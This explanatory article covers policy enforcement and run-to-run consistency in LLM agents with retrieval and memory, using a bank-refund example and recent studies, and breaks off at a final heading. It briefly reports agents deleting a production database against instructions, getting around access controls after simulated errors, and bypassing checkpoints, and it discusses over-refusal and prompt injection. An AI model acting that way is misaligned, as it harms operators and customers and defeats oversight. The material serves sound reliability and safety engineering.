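# Consistency and policy enforcement in multi-step LLM agents that use retrieval and memory

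## What is an agent pipeline, and what does it mean to enforce a policy in one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare reports and write code. Many agents can also search a collection of documents (retrieval) and keep information from earlier steps or sessions (memory). The model, loop, tools, retrieval and memory together make up an agent pipeline.

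Whoever runs such a pipeline usually has rules for it. For example, a coding agent may edit files but must not touch the live database. Here, a *policy* is a rule set by the operator or the user about what the agent must or must not do. A *violation* is an executed action or a sent message that the policy forbids. Other fields use the word "policy" differently. Baracaldo (2026), in the IBM Research survey *From Alignment to Access Control*, found that security engineers use it for formal access rules, application developers for limits on what an agent does and in which order, and AI researchers for broad norms such as avoiding flattery. In reinforcement learning, it can also mean the trained model itself.

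### One run, step by step

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. A conventional workflow program calls the same functions in the same order every time. An agent may finish in a few steps or take thousands, and two runs on the same task may follow different routes.

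*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The code around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. The model cannot run the function itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message.

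Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so the text keeps growing. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, but every model has a *context window*, a maximum amount of text for a single call. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called *compaction*. The *trace* is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their results and its messages in one run.

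Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant of this kind. The assistant may refund at most 50 euros in fees per conversation, and anything above that goes to staff. It has tools for searching the bank's manual, listing an account's recent fees, issuing a refund and referring a case to staff. A customer writes that the bank has wrongly charged two card fees of 30 euros each, and asks for both back.

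1. The harness builds the first prompt. It holds the bank's instructions, including the 50-euro limit, the descriptions of the tools, a saved note that this customer prefers short answers, and the new message.
2. The model requests a search of the manual for card fees. The harness runs the search and appends the best-matching paragraph, which repeats the limit.
3. The model requests the list of recent fees. The harness appends the two charges.
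4. The model requests a refund of 30 euros. The harness executes the call, the money moves, and a confirmation joins the history.
5. The model either refers the second fee to staff and tells the customer so, or requests another refund of 30 euros, which brings the total to 60.

Nothing in the loop so far prevents that second refund. The harness executes any well-formed call the model produces, and each of the two calls is below the limit on its own.

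### Retrieval and memory both deliver text

The manual search in step 2 was retrieval, and the saved note in step 1 was memory. Older retrieval systems searched once, with the user's question, before the model wrote anything. In an agent, searching is one of the actions the model can choose, and the model writes the query. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of research on such systems, describes this formally. Let Mₜ be everything in the agent's working memory at step t. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on Mₜ. If the action is a search that returns oₜ, then Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}. The result is added to working memory, and the model draws again.

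Under that formula, a retrieved document can influence the agent only by changing what the model reads before it samples the next action. Because the action is sampled, an identical working memory can lead to a different action on another run.

Memory works in much the same way. Short-term memory is the growing context. Long-term memory is a store that outlives the session, and in one common design the harness searches it for relevant entries, which is retrieval over the agent's own past. A bigger context window doesn't replace this store because, as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a longer window enlarges working memory but keeps nothing from one session to the next. Some products use something simpler than a searchable store. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its coding agent Claude Code text files, some with instructions that people write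 and some with notes that the model writes for later. The harness loads the instructions at the start of each session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, whichever comes first.

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists what the model receives during a run: system instructions, retrieved evidence, memory, earlier turns, policy constraints, and untrusted content from users and tools. The policy sentence about 50 euros reaches the model through the same channel as the customer's complaint. The harness attaches labels, and Bolin gives their order of priority in OpenAI's interface as system, developer, user, assistant. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.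 On this view, training the model to favour instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C is worried about attackers who hide commands in documents, but an honest customer's repeated requests for the second 30 euros are also text in the prompt.

### Correct, consistent, compliant, enforced

People often run four properties together when they call an agent "reliable".

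*Correctness* means that the agent produced the right outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from what the agent reports. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the bank example, the right outcome is that one fee has been refunded to the account and the other is in a colleague's queue.

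*Consistency* is the degree to which repeated runs of the same agent on the same task behave alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) requires both the same outcome and a similar trajectory, or sequence of steps. There are several ways to measure this.

*Compliance* means that a given run contained no violation. Judging compliance requires reading the trace, because the end state can look fine even after a violation. For example, an assistant that refunds the right fee may still have broken a rule if it didn't first check who was asking.

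*Enforcement* is a property of the pipeline, not of any single run. A pipeline enforces a rule if some mechanism that does not depend on the model's choices prevents forbidden actions from taking effect, whatever the model proposes.

Imagine the customer's request arriving in a hundred identical conversations, with four different assistants:

| Behaviour over 100 runs | Correct | Consistent | Compliant | Enforced |
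|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds both fees every time | Never | Yes | Never | No |
| Refuses any refund every time | Never | Yes | Always | No |
| Refunds one fee and refers the other in 97 runs, refunds both in 3 | In 97 runs | Nearly | In 97 runs | No |
| Requests the second refund in 40 runs; a check blocks it, and the assistant then refers the fee | Always | In outcome, less so in steps | Always | Yes |

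The assistant in the top row is perfectly consistent and breaks the rule every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately score outcome consistency separately from ability, so an agent that always fails gets full marks, just like one that always succeeds.

An assistant that refuses every request never violates the limit, but it is useless. Failing to do what the policy permits or requires is called *over-refusal*, and a count of violations doesn't measure it. Kaptein and colleagues likewise point out that an enforcement system that blocks every task prevents all violations but also stops any work from being completed.

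The 97-out-of-100 assistant may be the most troublesome in practice, because its violations are easy to miss in testing. A tester who tries it 30 times has about a 40 percent chance of seeing none (0.97 to the power of 30). Wrong amounts are also a realistic worry. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 simulated airline-service tasks, with another language model judging the traces. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across all the models, although the newest ones broke rules much less often overall.

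Whether a run counts as correct also depends on which outcomes the test's designers expected. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The test marked the run as a failure, even though the user got a better result than the designers had foreseen.

### Guidance and enforcement

Repeating the rule in the prompt, retrieving the manual page and saving a memory note all change the probability that the model proposes a given action. Let p be the probability that the model requests a forbidden refund in one conversation. If nothing blocks the request, p is also the violation rate. Better wording might reduce p from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, but a bank with 100,000 such conversations a year would still have about 100 violations, down from 3,000.

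A *gate* is a check between the model's proposed tool call and its execution, which allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person. If g is the probability that the gate lets a forbidden call through, the violation rate becomes p × g. Code that adds the requested amount to the refunds already made in the conversation, and compares the sum with 50, has g = 0 as long as it has the right figures and every refund has to pass through it. The value of p then no longer matters for violations, though it still matters for how often the assistant runs into a wall. (How to build such checks is a subject in itself.)

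Kaptein and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of the routes an agent may take. Prompts make bad routes less likely but don't remove them. Access control, which decides which tools an agent may use, does remove routes, but only by blocking whole tools. Taking away the refund tool would enforce the 50-euro limit, but it would also prevent the refunds that the limit allows.

They also separate *voluntary* compliance from *enforced* compliance, a distinction that is easy to get wrong when building a system. If the bank gives the model a limit checker as a tool and instructs it to call the tool before every refund, the model may skip the call. If the same code runs inside the harness and every refund request must go through it, the model cannot skip the check. Timing also matters, because a nightly audit of the logs would catch the 60-euro conversation only after the money had gone.

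In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) describes a division of labour in which the generative model proposes actions and the architecture around it validates, executes, limits and records them. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Claude Code documentation, which describes memory files as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic warns that strict compliance is not guaranteed and that the model may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. To block an action that must never happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

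Some use the word "enforce" more loosely. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, complains that rule files and memory banks for coding agents "just add text" which the agent can disregard. Yet it also uses "enforcement" for a step in one of its own remedies, where the agent picks out the relevant rules and places them at the top of the prompt. This may well help, but it is still guidance by the definition above.

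### Which rules can have hard enforcement?

Baracaldo's framework, published in September 2026, classifies each pairing of a rule with a mechanism along three dimensions. The first is how the rule is defined, from *strict* to *fuzzy*. The second is the type of mechanism, from *hard* (deterministic, often with guarantees) to *soft* (reliant on a machine-learning model and liable to fail at random). The third is where the mechanism sits in the application, such as inside the model or at the point where the model calls a tool. The paper is a survey that also makes an argument, and it contains no experiments of its own.

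A ban on certain words is strict, and a simple list can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzier and needs a trained classifier. A rule against flattery is fuzzier still, and no deterministic mechanism for enforcing it exists, so Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available. Baracaldo considers it a mistake to use a soft mechanism for a strict rule when a hard one is available, and calls asking the model to follow a rule "Pretty Please" enforcement. In the leading example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A rule against writing to a database is about as strict as a rule can be, and ordinary access permissions have long been used to enforce such rules.

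This sort of failure can happen without an attacker. Baracaldo cites an experiment by Jha and colleagues in which agents encountered simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7 percent of the affected runs, the agents went on to take dangerous actions, such as getting around access controls.

The bank's manual would contain rules of both kinds. "At most 50 euros per conversation" is strict, since a program can add up the refunds and compare the total with the limit. "Refund a fee only if the bank was at fault" requires a judgement about the customer's story. A gate that only adds up refunds can't check this second rule, so it would allow an assistant to give 50 euros to everyone who asks.

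This is one reason prompts are still useful under the framework. Baracaldo accepts describing the rules to the model so that it plans sensibly, but objects to treating that description as enforcement. Without the description, the bank's assistant might promise the customer 60 euros and then have its second refund blocked. The gate on the refund tool stops the payment but does not check the message in which the assistant made the promise.

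A hard control can also be wrong. The framework counts pattern matching for social security numbers as a hard control, but a pattern written for digits, though deterministic, will always miss a number spelled out in words. A gate that compares each refund separately with 50 euros is also deterministic, but it would approve both payments of 30.

A good check can also fail if the agent has a way around it. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the agent's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent able to write and run code might call a service directly and bypass the checkpoint. If the bank's assistant also had a general tool for adjusting account balances, even a flawless check on the refund tool would not enforce the 50-euro limit.

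## Does an agent act the same way twice?

An agent usually doesn't act the same way twice. Given the same customer and the same message, the bank's assistant might search the manual first in one run and go straight to the fee list in the next. Many such differences are harmless, but some affect whether the customer gets back 30 euros or 60.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

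pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*. The software that runs the model then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of an invented support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or refuse, and treats each action as one token for simplicity. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so the agent does something other than the most likely action, the lookup, in more than a third of its runs. The probability of a lookup rises to 87 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at T = 2.

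A one-token difference can matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, where it often changes only the wording. The agent may make a different tool call, and the result then stays in the prompt for every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compare two runs of a coding agent on the same task in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class, searched a single file, and eventually put new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory, and succeeded.

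The world outside the model can also change between runs. A new fee may appear on the account, or a tool may time out. If the manual search returns another paragraph, or the harness loads another memory note, the model is no longer answering the same prompt. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed can reproduce the draws under matched conditions but can't keep a database row from changing.

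### What temperature zero fixes

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so most software takes the highest-scoring token every time at that setting. This removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical output.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model gave 80 different responses when asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

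The cause is the server's workload. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives slightly different scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines wrote arithmetic routines that keep the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26. A company that rents its model through someone else's service usually can't make this change itself.

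Setting the temperature to zero seems to delay differences between an agent's runs more than prevent them. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero moved the median first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56. It didn't reduce the spread in overall scores between repeated runs for any of the agents. With one of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer issues at temperature zero, 20 percent compared with 31 percent at its recommended temperature.

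Agents seem more consistent on short tasks with fixed tools. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models five times each on 20 research questions. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 different sequences. GPT-5's average fell only slightly, from 1.6 sequences at temperature 0.7 to 1.4 at zero. The setting may not have had any effect on GPT-5, since *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't choose that model's temperature.

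Even an agent that always acted the same way on identical prompts might act differently when customers word the same request differently. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased task instructions without changing their meaning, many models succeeded less often.

### Counting successes over several runs

The usual measure of repeated success is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent runs. It comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and later benchmarks in that family, such as τ-Banking, also use it. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a programmer can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but not bank refunds, where the first attempt may already have moved money.

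If an agent succeeds at one particular task with probability p, then pass^k for that task is p^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it is 70 / 210, or 33 percent. Putting 8/10 straight into p⁴ would give 41 percent, and that shortcut overestimates on average. The last step is to average the estimates over all tasks.

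Pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds on all four runs of a task, has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60 percent of the time on the other half has an average success rate of 80 percent. Its pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2, or about 56 percent. Raising the 80 percent average to the fourth power gives only 41 percent, because this treats every task as equally likely to succeed.

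The gap can be much wider in real data. The first two rows below come from Bjarnason and colleagues, and the third is a τ-bench result that Mehta cites.

| Agent | Single-run success | k | Single-run success to the power k | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 34.4% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, customer service | 60% | 8 | 1.7% | 25% |

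These agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so a bank could have staff take the kinds of request that the agents handle unreliably. The same arithmetic works for compliance if a "success" means a run without a violation.

Measuring consistency requires repeated testing, but many published scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that such a score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. When Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question at random from a larger set, the four models were ranked in the wrong order in 29 percent of the draws. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that span several applications,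 where an agent makes more decisions and so has more chances to diverge early.

### Fifty steps at 99 percent

A popular, pessimistic estimate of how often agents complete long tasks assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

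Agents often recover from their errors. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five, only 0.2 percent of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate rises to about 90 percent. There is some evidence that agents recover from tool failures. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, most models' success rates hardly fell. This is weaker evidence that agents recover from their own mistakes, which don't come with an error message.

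The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. Suppose nine tasks in ten carry no risk of failure, and each step of the tenth has a 10 percent chance of failing. The average step succeeds 99 percent of the time, but about 90 percent of long runs succeed, because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. The calculation can also be too optimistic. If mistakes become more likely as the history gets longer, an error rate measured on short tasks is too low for long ones.

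The assumption about recovery fits only some of the steps that the bank's assistant takes. The assistant can repeat a bad search of the manual, but it can't easily take back money that the customer has already received. The number of irreversible actions in a run therefore matters more than the number of steps.

### Same tools, different arguments

Pass^k only compares how runs end. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compares what happens along the way, with two measures.

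*Tool-sequence similarity* looks only at the names of the tools and their order. For two runs with tool lists s and s′, it is

1 − EditDistance(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The overall figure is the average over all pairs of runs. *Argument consistency* compares the details of the calls. If A and B are the sets of name-value pairs in two calls at the same position, it is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, again averaged.

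In one run, the bank's assistant searches the manual, lists the fees, refunds one fee and refers the other. A second run takes the same first three steps but ends with another refund. The two four-step sequences differ by one substitution, so their similarity is 0.75. If both runs instead make a single refund call for account 417, one for 30 euros and the other for 60, their sequence similarity is 1 because the tool names are identical. Their argument consistency is only 0.33, because the calls share one pair (the account) out of three distinct pairs.

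Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, which gave 1,140 traces. The agents mostly followed the same procedure (mean sequence similarity 0.87) but filled in the details less consistently (mean argument consistency 0.69). Argument consistency was lower on vague requests like "What should I focus on this week?" (0.52) than on clearly specified ones (0.72). The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

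Runs were also correct more often when sequence similarity was high (90 percent at a similarity of 0.90 or above, compared with 61 percent below that). Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

That conclusion shouldn't be applied to spending limits. Many of the differences were minor, such as a different search phrase or date format, and none of the 19 tasks included a cap on an amount. In the bank example, a single argument can determine whether a run complies with the policy or violates it.

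The study also reports that 60 percent of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so the first two steps made up most of the run. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 to 2025, and all ran at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so live tools would probably add more variation.

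### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

A hard task might produce both varied behaviour and wrong answers, without one causing the other. Mehta's main experiment checks for this possibility. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Each question requires combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent could search for titles, open a text or give its final answer.

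Even with only three tools, ten runs produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the model, where they used four or more. Question difficulty explains a good part of this gap. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude.

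On some questions, the agents repeated the same mistakes across runs. Mehta reports that these consistently wrong cases were 5.5 to 10 percent of questions and made up 61 percent of Claude's errors. An early wrong step, often the first search query, commits the agent to a path, and it may well take the same path on another run. This is a direct reason to doubt that errors are independent, and it explains why taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by only 2 points at most.

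It worked better to answer only when all three runs agreed. For three of the models, accuracy rose to 87 or 88 percent, though they answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. Gemini gained about one point. The method costs three times as much, and it suits agents that only read. Three runs of an agent that issues refunds could pay the same refund three times, so a bank would have to compare the proposed actions in a simulation first.

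### Training for consistency

A team at the software company SAP has tried to make consistency a training target. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, start two independent runs from the same point s in a conversation and add up how much their actions disagree:

U(s, s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions at step t of the two runs, and E is the average over many pairs of runs. GPT-4.1 judges the distance d, which is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if it is unclear. The factor γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. Since the measure compares actions by position, two runs that book the same hotel and flight in opposite orders count as contradicting each other twice.

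Collecting new pairs of runs for every score would be slow, so a small neural network learns to predict the divergence U from the conversation so far. During fine-tuning, the agent receives a higher reward when the predicted U is lower.

The team tried this on four small Qwen models and two benchmarks. They measured variation as the standard deviation of an agent's progress scores over repeated runs, divided by the mean. Variation fell in seven of eight settings, by half in the best one, and average progress improved slightly in all eight. However, the main tests used only eight tasks per benchmark, so a single task can noticeably change the results.

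In the eighth setting, variation rose by 14 percent. The team traced this to one task where the trained agent failed more regularly than before and average progress dropped from 0.375 to 0.125. In another setting, variation fell by 27 percent, but single-run success also fell, from 29.7 to 25.0 percent. The reward does not measure correctness or compliance with rules, so an assistant that refunds both fees the same way every time would have a divergence of zero, the best possible score.

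### Is reliability keeping up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure this. They use twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to faults and rephrasing, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested agents on the airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

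Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their chances of success but only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Yagubyan's results give slight support to this pattern, as GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent of the six models.

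The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare but severe failures. This is why the same study could find that reliability nearly plateaued while rule violations fell sharply, since a model can get better at following rules without becoming much more repeatable.

In the consistency results, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. The order is unimportant for many tasks, but it matters for rules about procedure. If the bank requires an identity check before any refund, an agent can take exactly the same actions in two runs and break the rule in only one of them.

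The study used a single harness for each benchmark, so other harnesses might give different profiles. Five runs are also too few to catch rare failures reliably. The framework scores outcome consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs, so the score is lowest, at 0, when the agent succeeds half the time. The bank assistant that goes wrong in 3 of 100 conversations would get through five test runs without a mistake about 86 percent of the time and receive a perfect score.

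## What do retrieval and memory add to reliability?

Retrieval and memory help with failures where the model lacks a fact it needs. A bank's assistant that has never read the fee rules will get refunds wrong however consistently it behaves, and so will one that can no longer see that it refunded a fee ten minutes ago.

### What retrieval supplies

A model's training data ends at some date and rarely includes a company's internal documents, so an agent usually has to look up anything recent or private. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a search can add. One of its benchmarks, LongMemEval-s, has 500 questions about past chats. Each question comes with a history of about 50 sessions, only a few of which help to answer it.

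They deliberately used an ordinary retrieval method. The software cuts the history into chunks of roughly 1,000 characters and searches them by keyword and by *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A small model then ranks the results, and the best chunks go into the prompt. In the two-round version, the main model can trigger one more search if the first results look insufficient.

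Without any history, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B answered 9 percent of the questions correctly. With two-round retrieval it answered 72 percent, almost as many as when it received exactly the passages marked as evidence (73 percent). GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model tested on 100 of the questions, went from 18 to 90 percent.

Retrieval also did better than pasting in the whole history, which gave 59 percent for the Qwen model and 84 percent for Luna. The whole history contains everything a search could find, so the extra text presumably made the answer harder to spot. On MINT-Eval, however, where the questions involve many similar and changing facts, Luna scored 40 percent with the whole history and 35 percent with retrieval.

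### Kinds of memory

Researchers often sort an agent's memory by what it holds. *Working memory* tracks the current task, including unfinished steps, such as a fee the assistant has yet to refer to staff. *Episodic memory* records what happened and when, such as a 30-euro refund this morning. *Semantic memory* holds lasting facts, such as the fact that the customer has a joint account. *Procedural memory* keeps methods that worked, such as the search terms that find the right page of the manual. In practice, a single store often holds several of these types.

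In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) removed such memory stores one at a time from a simulated care service. Their system receives reports from sensors, carers and professionals, proposes a response, checks it against the rules and follows up until someone has dealt with the problem. It has an *outcome memory* of verified results instead of a procedural memory. The test consists of 18 short cases, such as a delayed test result or a patient who has withdrawn permission to contact a relative.

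| Part removed | Cases passed (of 18) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Nothing |
| Episodic memory | 17 | A repeated alert triggered the same action twice |
| Semantic memory | 16 | The system contacted a relative after the patient had withdrawn consent, and disclosed information to the wrong recipient |
| Working memory | 12 | All six unfinished tasks disappeared |
| Outcome memory | 12 | The system recorded none of five finished tasks as finished, and reopened a resolved request |
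| Policy gate | 13 | Five forbidden calls went through |

When Medda and Gong removed semantic memory but kept the gate running, the gate let the two forbidden calls through because it had no record of the patient's current consent or of who was allowed to receive the information. A gate therefore needs memory if its rule depends on facts from earlier. But memory did not replace the gate, since the system made five forbidden calls without the gate when all four memory stores were intact.

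The test is small, and the researchers wrote the cases from the requirements their system was meant to satisfy. The tools were mock-ups, and the test program used a fixed proposal for each case instead of running a language model. The results show which functions depend on which records, but not how often a real model would make these mistakes.

### Reminding the agent at the right moment

Storing a fact doesn't ensure that it affects the next step. An agent may read a requirement early on and break it much later, even though the requirement is still in its context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this *behavioural state decay* and proposes running a second model, the memory agent, alongside the model that acts.

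At every step, the memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its memory bank. The bank contains knowledge entries (requirements and verified facts), procedural entries (what the acting model tried and what happened) and progress notes that the acting model never sees. The memory agent updates the bank, then either writes a short reminder for the acting model's next call or adds nothing.

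In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although a tool had shown an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the acting model paid compensation because of the claim. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting model to rely on the verified record. In another conversation, a reminder stopped the acting model from changing a basic-economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. Successful reminders often came just before a tool call that would change a record.

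On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench with 278 customer-service tasks, the memory agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 55.0 to 61.8 percent. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the rate from 37.6 to 45.9 percent, or seven more tasks out of 85. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, gained only about 2.5 points on each benchmark. The τ²-Bench scores come from a single conversation per task, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

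Wu and colleagues also compared several ways of using the second model on τ²-Bench. Their figure for the full system is slightly lower in this comparison than in their main result.

| What Claude Sonnet 4.5 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 58.6% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| A reminder only when the memory agent chose to write one | 61.2% |
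| Advice from the second model, without a memory bank | 60.8% |
| Search results from Mem0, a general memory product | 60.8% |

Selective reminders beat showing the whole bank by 2.6 points, or about seven tasks, but reminding the model at every step worked just as well. The researchers put more weight on an average that treats the airline, retail and telecom tasks equally. On that average, selective reminders scored 64.3 percent and reminders at every step scored 63.5 percent, which is also too close to show whether choosing the moment matters.

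Much of the gain may come from having a better model review the conversation, rather than from memory. The second model, Claude Opus 4.6, is stronger than the acting model, Sonnet, and its advice without a memory bank brought most of the improvement. The bank did seem to make the advice steadier, since without it success on the airline tasks fell to 62 percent, below the 68 percent that Sonnet achieved alone.

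This design adds a call to a frontier model at every step. A cheaper memory agent may not help unless it is trained. On a different set of command-line tasks, the acting model did slightly worse with an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as its memory agent than with no memory agent. After the memory agent was trained, the acting model did slightly better than with none.

### Learning from past cases

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested memory that lasts across conversations, in a setting close to the bank example. It used the 97 tasks of τ-Banking, where the agent starts with no business rules and has to search about 700 policy documents. Every version of the agent had this search, so any gain from memory came on top of retrieval.

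Each version attempted every task four times. One kept nothing between attempts. Another found out after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. The two learning versions then wrote a short rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", which they could search for in later conversations.

With the open model Mistral Large, average success was 6.4 percent without memory, 10.3 percent with verdicts and 17.0 percent with corrections. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's average from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. The improvement built up over repeated attempts. With corrections, Mistral passed 9 tasks on the first attempt, before the memory held any lesson from the same task, and 23 on the fourth.

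Mistral's pass^4 was 3.1 percent in all three versions. This is partly because an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times still scores zero on that task. But Mistral also failed tasks it had already passed. After a success, it succeeded again only 65 percent of the time with corrections, compared with 88 percent when it learned from verdicts alone.

One objection is that the agent received the answer to a task and was then given the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that rules written by one model helped the other. Mistral reached 28.9 percent with the rules Sonnet had collected. However, that test used the same 97 tasks, so it doesn't show that the rules would help with new kinds of request.

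There is some evidence that lessons from other tasks don't help much, at least on this benchmark. The agents attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks the memory held lessons from most of the others. First attempts still succeeded about as often as they did without memory. The researchers think this is because the tasks are largely unrelated. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each version of the experiment only once.

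How a lesson is stored also seems to matter. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested a memory that records which tool followed which in past tasks and suggests the next one. Across nine models and two benchmarks, it seldom helped significantly, and where it did, the agent needed more than twice as many model calls. Most of the gain remained when the suggestions were random or left out, so the benefit probably came from the extra computation. The same experience stored as written advice worked better and needed almost no extra calls.

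### Elaborate memory against plain search

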